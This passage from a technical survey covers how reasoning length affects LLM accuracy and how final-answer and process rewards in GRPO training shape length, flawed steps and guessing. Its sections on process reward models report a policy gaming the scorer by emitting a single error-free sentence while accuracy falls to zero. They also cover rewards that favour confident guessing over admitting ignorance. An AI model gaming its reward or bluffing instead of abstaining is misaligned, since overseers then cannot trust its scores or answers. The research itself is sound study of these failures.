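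For a fair comparison, researchers can take several responses to the same problem and check whether the longer ones are wrong more often. Even if they are, this doesn't prove that length causes errors. A model that starts with a bad idea may write a lot trying to make it work and still fail, in which case the bad idea caused both the length and the wrong answer. To rule this out, researchers have to change the length themselves.

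### Forcing a model to continue

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) varied the length of reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses. They shortened chains by capping the number of tokens, and lengthened them by replacing the model's end-of-reasoning marker with "Wait", sometimes repeatedly, so that it kept generating.

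Accuracy on GSM8K's school-level word problems rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average chain grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. Two larger distilled models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, showed a similar rise and fall, as did tests on MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

Forced continuation shows that a model can abandon a right answer, but it's weak evidence about the chains a model writes when left alone. Nobody would normally get a 15,980-token chain for a school word problem. The model had tried to stop many times, and each "Wait" suggested that its answer needed changing. Its training probably contained very little text like this. The drop in Qwen3-4B's accuracy when Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" by rule supports this objection.

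The decline also starts later and is much smaller on hard problems. Zhou and colleagues forced two 32-billion-parameter models to use fixed budgets on 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Reasoning budget, in tokens | DeepSeek-R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2 | 24.8 |
| 2,000 | 37.8 | 33.2 |
| 4,000 | 46.5 | 41.8 |
| 8,000 | 53.8 | 47.1 |
| 12,000 | 55.8 | 47.6 |
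| 16,000 | 54.9 | 45.8 |

DeepSeek-R1-32B's score rose by more than 16 problems out of 60 up to 12,000 tokens, then fell by about half a problem. On MATH-500, the best budget was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and 7,500 for the hardest.

Ghosal and colleagues suggest that forced thinking mainly makes a model's answers more varied. In their simplified picture, answers lie along a line and follow a normal distribution, and the reward is a bell curve centred on the best answer. Let $d$ be the distance between the model's average answer and the best one, and let $v$ be the variance of the answers plus the variance of the reward curve. The average reward is then

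$$\frac{e^{-d^2/(2v)}}{\sqrt{2\pi v}}$$

If the distance is 2 and the reward curve has a variance of 1, a model whose answers never vary earns a reward of about 0.054. The reward peaks at 0.121 when the answers have a variance of 3, because some of them land near the target. At a variance of 24, many answers land far away and the reward falls to 0.074. Ghosal and colleagues found that the small model's answers became more varied as they added "Wait", and they conclude that the early gains in accuracy are an illusion.

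More varied guessing could hardly have raised Qwen3's score from 25.0% to 58.3%, because an AIME answer is one of 1,000 whole numbers and a near miss earns no credit. Growing variation explains the decline more convincingly than it explains the gain.

### Tasks where longer reasoning hurts

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which models get worse as they reason for longer. In their controlled setup, they told a model to use all of a given token budget, or set OpenAI's models to low, medium or high effort. In their natural setup, they didn't mention a budget. They sampled five responses to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy across the ranks. Every question contributes one response to each rank, so the longer responses don't come from harder questions than the shorter ones.

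One group of tasks hid a trivial counting question among irrelevant details. In one example, you have a board game and a video game of unknown type, and the question is how many games you have. The added details include a 13% probability that the games come from abroad and a 61% probability that the board game came from your friend and the video game from your friend's friend. Your friend also thinks it highly unlikely that you have more than 38 games and highly likely that the number of games is divisible by 2.

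The answer is 2, which Claude Opus 4 gave with its reasoning mode off. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it noticed several times that the problem names two games, but each time it went back to the percentages to look for a hidden meaning. It then multiplied 13 by 2 and answered 26, pointing out that 26 is even and less than 38.

On such questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned longer. In the natural setup, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on questions with five distractors fell from about 70% for its shortest responses to about 30% for its longest.

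The other main tasks were predicting students' grades from their habits and solving logic puzzles, in which the model works out the order of several people from a long list of clues. The nine models differed widely:

| Task | When told to reason for longer | In the longer of their own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, with mathematical distractors | Claude models got worse, o3 and o3-mini stayed nearly perfect, and Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B improved | Claude and open models got worse, and o3 and o3-mini stayed nearly perfect |
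| Counting, with Python code as the distractor | Claude models got worse and OpenAI's improved | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 got worse, and most others changed little |
| Predicting grades without examples | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 got worse, and Qwen3-32B improved | Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini got worse, and most others showed no clear trend |
| Logic puzzles | Claude models and o3-mini improved, and the others showed no clear trend | All nine models got worse |

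On logic puzzles, Claude models and o3-mini became more accurate when told to think for longer, yet each model's longer responses were less accurate than its shorter ones. Those responses probably became long because they had already gone wrong. If length itself caused the errors, telling the models to think for longer should have made them less accurate. Gema and colleagues found that in the shortest responses the models worked through the clues systematically, while in the longest they often tested one arrangement after another and questioned deductions they had already made.

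On the counting questions, by contrast, the Claude models got worse in both setups, which is much better evidence that the extra reasoning did harm. They got worse even when the prompt said they didn't have to use the whole budget, so the instruction to use every token can't be the only cause.

In the grades task, study hours had a correlation of 0.73 with students' real grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to study hours and more to sleep and stress. For one student whose grade was 7.3 out of 10, the model predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a short reasoning budget and 5 with a long one, because it increasingly treated the student's nine hours of daily exercise as harmful to the grade. Showing the models some other students' records and grades removed this problem for all except o3-mini.

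OpenAI's o3 mostly ignored the distractors but made mistakes when the wording was familiar. One question mentions a room of people and the chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but models often treated the question as the well-known birthday problem and started calculating. In the controlled setup, o3 did better when the question contained more distractors, apparently because the extra text made the problem harder to recognise.

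These tasks were designed to make long reasoning fail, so they don't show how often it fails in ordinary use. On four standard sets of arithmetic problems, including one with simple irrelevant facts, the models tested didn't get noticeably worse with more reasoning. Distractors about philosophy or human biases also had little effect on the counting questions. Irrelevant material apparently has to look as if it could be part of the calculation to make the answers much worse.

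*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested more realistic distractions on 11 benchmarks by adding an unrelated document, an old conversation or a misleading passage written to resemble the question. With the misleading passages, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 48.0, although its AIME 2025 score fell only from 87.7% to 83.2%. When five responses to each question were ranked by length, the longer ones were less accurate on every benchmark that included distractors. Without distractors, longer responses were more accurate on some tasks. The distractors therefore contributed to the link between length and error, beyond any general tendency for failed attempts to be long.

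Longer reasoning may harm larger models less. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested whether models follow stray instructions in reference text. Turning on reasoning made Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters worse at ignoring these instructions, but it helped larger models. However, DeepSeek-R1, which is far larger than the other open models Gema and colleagues tested, had the steepest decline on the counting questions.

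The commercial models Gema and colleagues tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is also from 2025. Frontier models have improved a great deal since, so these results don't show whether the newest ones still fail this way.

### Right answers that the model later changes

Caldarella and colleagues checked when the right answer first appeared in each reasoning chain. They cut the chain after every step and added a sentence in which the model says it has suddenly found the answer, which forced it to give one. When an interim answer was right, they called the remaining reasoning verbose if the final answer was also right, since it only wasted computation, and harmful if the final answer was wrong.

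By this measure, Qwen3 reached a correct interim answer but did not give it as its final answer on 33.3% of AIME 2025 problems and 22.1% of GPQA questions. If it had stopped at its first correct answer, it would have scored 91.7% on AIME instead of 58.3%, using an average of about 30 steps instead of 370.

Only someone with the answer key could stop a model at that moment, and the method also counts lucky guesses. Checking hundreds of interim answers and accepting any correct one is closer to measuring pass@k than ordinary accuracy. On a question with four options, 20 random guesses would include the right answer 99.7% of the time, and Qwen3's GPQA chains averaged about 125 steps. Qwen3's successive answers aren't independent guesses, but some of the "lost" answers were probably just guesses.

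Caldarella and colleagues argue against this explanation by comparing question formats in tests of models that read both text and images. When a model got a question right at some point, it later lost the answer in 11% of multiple-choice cases and 24% of free-form ones. Lucky guesses should be more common in multiple choice, so if they explained the losses, the multiple-choice rate should be higher. However, the two formats used different questions, and the free-form ones may have been harder or led to longer chains with more chances to change the answer.

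Some changes of answer were clearly reasoning mistakes. When asked which animal would decline if gulls disappeared from a food web, one model first gave the correct answer, krill, then switched to herring, even though herring would increase according to its own explanation. A judge model classified 4,842 harmful chains from the tests with images. Calculation errors were not the leading cause for any model on any benchmark, and most of the chains went wrong through faulty logic or a new misreading of the image. This is another reason to doubt that chains go wrong because small, independent slips accumulate until one ruins the answer.

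Zhou and colleagues also counted how often answers changed under forced budgets on AIME, and reported that changes from right to wrong became more common than the reverse after about 7,000 tokens. The published counts can't be correct, because they include 142 changes from wrong to right and 31 from right to wrong between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens, a net gain of 111 right answers on only 60 problems. The accuracies in the earlier table are more plausible and show only a slight decline at the end.

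The researchers also read 80 of the cases in which the answer changed from right to wrong. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it. In one counting problem, it reached the correct answer, 220, within 4,000 tokens, then decided it had counted some cases twice and changed the answer to 198.

### Stopping early or trying several times

If a model often reaches the right answer before the end, it might help to stop once its answer settles. Caldarella and colleagues tested a rule that ends the reasoning when the interim answer has stayed the same for a set number of steps. The table gives averages for models that read text and images:

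| Stop when the answer has stayed the same for | Accuracy (%) | Average steps | Right answer lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (No early stopping) | 66.5 | 17.2 | 10.1 |
| 5 steps | 64.3 | 8.9 | 18.4 |
| 2 steps | 63.2 | 5.1 | 14.1 |

The rule cut up to 70% of the steps but lowered accuracy by two to three points, because an answer can be stable and still wrong. It stopped some chains that would have corrected themselves later.

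The last column is less trustworthy. Accuracy plus the share of lost answers should equal the share of questions the model got right at any point. That total rises from 76.6% without early stopping to 82.7% with the five-step rule, but stopping a chain early can't add right answers to it. Unless the researchers generated new chains for each rule, at least one of these figures must be wrong.

A model can also learn when to reason. DualMind-VLM, trained to choose between a quick answer and a long one, used about half as many steps as VL-Rethinker, a model trained to think at length. It was almost as accurate (66.3% against 66.6%) and lost fewer right answers (8.6% against 11.1%). The models' training also differed in other ways, so the choice of when to reason may not explain the whole difference.

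Ghosal and colleagues recommend dividing the same number of tokens among several independent attempts and taking the most common answer. With 16,000 tokens in total, this was up to 22% more accurate than extending a single chain with "Wait". This comparison favors their method, because forced chains of that length do worse than the model's ordinary ones. *Thinking Long, but Short* describes a variant called Shortest Majority Voting, which also factors in the length of each response when counting votes.

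Voting works when mistakes differ from one attempt to the next. If a model is right 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, a majority of five attempts is right about 68% of the time. If it's right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are always the same, voting lowers its accuracy to about 32%. If its wrong answers are scattered, the right answer can still win with far less than half the votes. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) similarly concludes that extra computation in general helps when the attempts are varied and something reliable can choose between them.

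Neither early stopping nor voting deals with the distractors themselves. Lee and colleagues tried to by rewarding Qwen3-4B during training for identifying the useful information in a prompt, as well as for answering correctly. With misleading passages in the prompt, its average score rose from 24.6 to 33.4, compared with 31.5 when only the answer earned a reward. Most of the improvement therefore came from training with distractors and rewarding correct answers.

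Short attempts are also a poor substitute for long ones when a problem needs many steps. Eight attempts of 2,000 tokens use as many tokens as one of 16,000, but in Zhou and colleagues' tests DeepSeek-R1-32B solved 37.8% of the AIME problems with a budget of 2,000 tokens and 54.9% with 16,000. Voting can pick the right answer only if it appears often enough among the short attempts, and a model that regularly runs out of tokens before finishing won't produce it.

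## What a final-answer reward teaches about length, flawed steps and guessing

A verifier that checks only the final answer gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, however the model reached it. It gives 0 for a wrong answer, for a response that ran out of tokens, and for an admission that the model doesn't know. GRPO uses that single number to adjust the probability of every token in the response. The effects on length, reasoning quality and guessing have different causes.

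### Long wrong answers and short right ones

GRPO originally averaged over the tokens in each response before averaging over the group. Leaving out the clip, it maximises the group's average of

$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}\left(\rho_{i,1}+\rho_{i,2}+\cdots+\rho_{i,|o_i|}\right)$$

where $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$ and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability ratio for its token $t$. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token gets a push of −0.01 in a 100-token response but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that this teaches a model to prefer long responses when it is wrong. For right answers the division favours short responses, because each of their tokens gets a larger upward push.

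The algorithm is at fault here, since the reward doesn't depend on length. PPO's formula contains no such division, but the researchers found it in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined.

Dr. GRPO, a correction to GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length, instead of the response's own length, so a token in a long wrong answer is penalized as much as one in a short wrong answer. It also stops dividing by the group's standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always or almost never solves. With two correct responses out of eight, the advantages become +0.75 for the correct responses and −0.25 for the wrong ones, instead of +1.73 and −0.58.

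The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH with GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer under both as the reward rose, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward's rise had slowed. Dr. GRPO prevented much of that growth and made wrong answers on five benchmarks substantially shorter. The paper shows this in graphs and gives no figures for the reduction.

The correction doesn't reliably improve accuracy. *VL Norm* (2025) compared the two methods on Countdown and mathematics and found a mean score of 0.680 for GRPO's original way of averaging and 0.662 for Dr. GRPO. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found the opposite on MATH-500, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 44.4% with Dr. GRPO and 39.8% with GRPO.

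It is also unclear how much of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's growth in length came from this bias. Liu and colleagues compared its answers to 500 MATH questions with those of its base model:

| Average length, in characters | Base model | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 621 | 4,965 |
| Wrong answers | 1,039 | 8,206 |

Wrong answers were about 1.7 times as long as right ones both before and after training. If the bias had caused most of the growth, that ratio should have risen. The averages leave out responses that hit the token limit, so they may hide some of the effect. The researchers attribute the greater length of wrong answers to harder questions.

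*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) also describes the bias as minor in GRPO, because the effects of right and wrong answers on the update roughly balance. It reports a larger effect in GSPO, a variant that computes one probability ratio for the whole response. In GSPO, right answers dominate the update, so responses tend to get shorter.

Reasoning length can collapse under GRPO too. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained on questions about sound ended up writing almost nothing before its answer. Its reward depended only on the outcome, so skipping the reasoning presumably lowered that reward very little.

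### Answers cut off by the token limit

A response that reaches the token limit has no final answer, so the verifier gives it 0 even if the model was about to get the problem right. This false negative, caused by the token limit, gives the model an incentive to write shorter responses.

Suppose 20% of a model's responses run out of tokens and 60% of the rest are correct, for an accuracy of 48%. If the model learns to finish every time without reasoning any better, its accuracy rises to 60%. *PAEC* (2026) set a limit of 3,072 tokens, which cut off about a tenth of responses at the start of training and few later on. Some of the early gain in such a run may come from learning to finish within the limit.

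DAPO, the GRPO variant mentioned earlier, offers two remedies, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out. One leaves unfinished responses out of the update altogether. The other subtracts a penalty that grows as a response approaches the limit:

$$\lambda\,\max\left(0,\ \frac{|o_i|-L_{\text{safe}}}{L_{\text{max}}-L_{\text{safe}}}\right)$$

With $\lambda$ = 1, a safe length of 12,000 tokens and a limit of 16,000, a response of 14,000 tokens loses 0.5.

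Neither remedy works everywhere. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that responses shortened less when unfinished ones were excluded, but one version of the exclusion lowered accuracy during training. According to Gupta and Joshi, exclusion helps when the token limit is short but not when it is long. On Countdown, *VL Norm* found that exclusion produced the longest responses, probably because running over the limit was no longer penalized. The gradual penalty produced the shortest responses, and neither method improved results.

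The training algorithm can worsen the loss of accuracy caused by strict length limits. *DLER* (2025) reports that these limits make rewards more variable, and that GRPO then distorts the advantages because it divides by each group's standard deviation. Calculating the standard deviation over the whole batch stabilised training and restored accuracy, while responses still got shorter.

A length penalty can improve accuracy. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with penalties of different strengths. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 19.5% on AIME 2024 without a penalty, averaging over 12,000 tokens per response, and 24.7% with a penalty that was weaker on hard problems, averaging about 6,600 tokens. Penalties that shortened responses much further generally lowered accuracy.

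Across these experiments, the models' most common answer to each problem kept getting more accurate as responses grew longer, even where the accuracy of single responses had levelled off or fallen. Longer responses differed from this majority answer more often. A developer who plans to use majority voting might therefore want a weaker length penalty than one whose users see only a single response.

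### Right answers from wrong steps

In the AIME answer described earlier, about a town's 900 residents, two arithmetic errors cancelled out and the model reached the right number. In training, a response like this gets the full reward. If it is one of two correct responses in a group of eight, the tokens in both errors get the same advantage, +1.73, as the rest of the text.

Two separate faults combine here. The reward can't detect the errors, and the algorithm spreads one advantage over every token.

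Correct responses often contain flawed reasoning. *FAPO* (2025) used Qwen3-32B to check the reasoning in several models' correct responses and found flaws in 20% to 40% of them. It then used accuracy on each problem as a proxy for the stage of learning, and found that the flawed share of correct responses stayed near 30% as accuracy rose. If that share holds at 30% while accuracy rises from 40% to 70%, flawed correct responses increase from 12 to 21 in every 100 responses, so training has more of them to reinforce.

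This is hard to reconcile with the theorem by Wen and colleagues that rewarding right answers favours sound reasoning. In their model, if sound reasoning is right 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10%, raising the share of sound responses from 20% to 80% should cut the share of correct answers that come from flawed reasoning from about 31% to 3%. One possible explanation is that many of the flaws Qwen3-32B found were small slips that rarely change the answer, so the reward does little to discourage them. Qwen3-32B may also have judged some sound steps to be flawed.

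An answer-only reward also penalizes good steps. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) tested this with two reasoning models, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B and a Qwen3 model of similar size. It kept the first 90% of each chain and had the model rewrite the rest. Some chains that had been correct now ended in a wrong answer, and a substantial fraction of the failed chains had been on track for a correct one. GRPO would have lowered the probability of every token in those failed chains. Short correct chains were less reliable than their reward implied, so training on them can reinforce answers that were right by luck.

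### Scoring each step

The obvious remedy is to reward the steps as well. Arunkumar and colleagues could do this with exact scores because a program could determine which factors decided each case under a security policy. No such program exists for mathematical arguments in ordinary language, so developers use a process reward model, a model trained to score each step of a solution.

Policies can exploit process reward models too. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using only a process reward model's score as the reward. In one run, the reward was the last estimate from Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter model, which estimates the chance of success after each step. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%.

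The other run used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scores each step for errors, and took the lowest step score as the reward. Within 100 steps the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy wrote only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", a sentence that contains no error.

To see how much of the Skywork gain came from style, the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Rewording lowered the average score from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model's solutions had averaged 0.246, so style accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% isn't necessarily better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems had barely moved. AIME problems are also very hard for a model this small, so accuracy might have stayed low even with a perfect reward.

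Tests on fixed solutions had shown little sign of this weakness. Rewording ordinary solutions changed both process reward models' scores by less than 0.1 in most cases. The Qwen model also resisted an attack that searched for strings of up to 100 tokens to raise its score, yet the policy exploited it with one sentence. However, deleting the question lowered the Qwen model's average score by only 0.07, so the score evidently depended little on whether a solution answered the question.

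Agrawal and colleagues therefore let the answer checker overrule the process reward model. Their method, VeriGate, uses ordinary GRPO whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers. It turns to step scores only when every answer is wrong, which was the case for 45.6% of MATH problems before they trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model. Each token in step $j$ is then scored by the sum of the step scores from there to the end:

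$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}$$

where $S_i$ is the number of steps in response $i$. A solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 gives its three steps 1.2, 0.3 and 0.1. GRPO's usual normalisation turns these sums into advantages. One possible weakness is that if step scores are never negative, adding steps raises the sum for all earlier ones, which could reward padding.

The table gives results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, in percent. The last column is calculated from the paper's scores:

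| Reward used in training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 71.1 | 39.8 | 24.8 |
| Product of step scores only | 31.2 | 14.2 | 10.0 |
| Product of step scores, only when every answer is wrong | 71.0 | 39.6 | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's sums, for every group | 67.7 | 34.0 | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | 72.1 | 41.6 | 27.8 |

Restricting step scores to groups with no correct answer made far more difference than how the scores were combined. The reported average improvement of about 20% is relative. The absolute gain was 3.0 points, about 70% of it from one benchmark, AMC. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain was 1.6 points, and training on step scores alone lowered performance by only about one point, so the severe damage may be limited to weaker models.

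The researchers also claim that VeriGate improves the reasoning itself. On difficult problems, a second process reward model gave its responses an average score of 0.142, compared with 0.033 for a policy trained on step scores alone. But both policies got only about 1.6% of the answers right. The higher score shows that VeriGate's policy was less specialised to the scorer it trained on, which is weaker evidence of better reasoning than an increase in correct answers would be.

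### Why guessing beats admitting ignorance

Under a 0-or-1 reward, "I don't know" always earns 0, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes that the best strategy is never to abstain. GRPO also favors guessing. If seven responses in a group of eight abstain and the eighth guesses correctly, the guess gets an advantage of +2.65. If the guess is wrong, all eight get a reward of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the wrong guess isn't penalized.

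*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −$k$, then answering with a probability $p$ of being right pays when

$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With a penalty of 3, guessing pays only above 75% confidence. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but that gives 67%.)

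The proposal is mainly about evaluation. Most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, so developers fall in the rankings if their models abstain when unsure. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 40 wrongly, while another answers 55 correctly and abstains on the rest. Under ordinary scoring, the first wins 60 to 55. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the first scores −60 and the second still scores 55. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* recommends stating the confidence threshold in each question's instructions and adding it to established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, because separate hallucination tests don't change the main rankings.

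Used as a training reward, the penalty would separate abstentions from wrong answers. In a group with two correct responses, three abstentions and three wrong answers, the advantages are:

| Response | Reward of 0 or 1 | Penalty of 3 for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.73 | +1.11 |
| "I don't know" | −0.58 | +0.52 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −1.26 |

However, reinforcement learning depends on occasional successes at hard problems. A model that solves a problem in 10% of its attempts would earn 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 on average by trying, so training would teach it to abstain before it could improve. The penalty also makes verifier errors more harmful. If the checker rejects 30% of correct answers, even a model that is always right would average 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and do better to abstain.

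A reward for stated confidence avoids the first problem. The model gives an answer and a probability $c$ that it is right, and the reward is

$$y - (c-y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy. A model with a 30% chance of being right averages −0.4 if it claims certainty and +0.09 if it states 30%. The best policy is to state the true probability, which earns $p^2$ on average, so attempting a hard problem still pays and getting better at it pays more. A checker that rejects 30% of correct answers would teach a model that is always right to claim only 70% confidence, but wouldn't teach it to stop answering.
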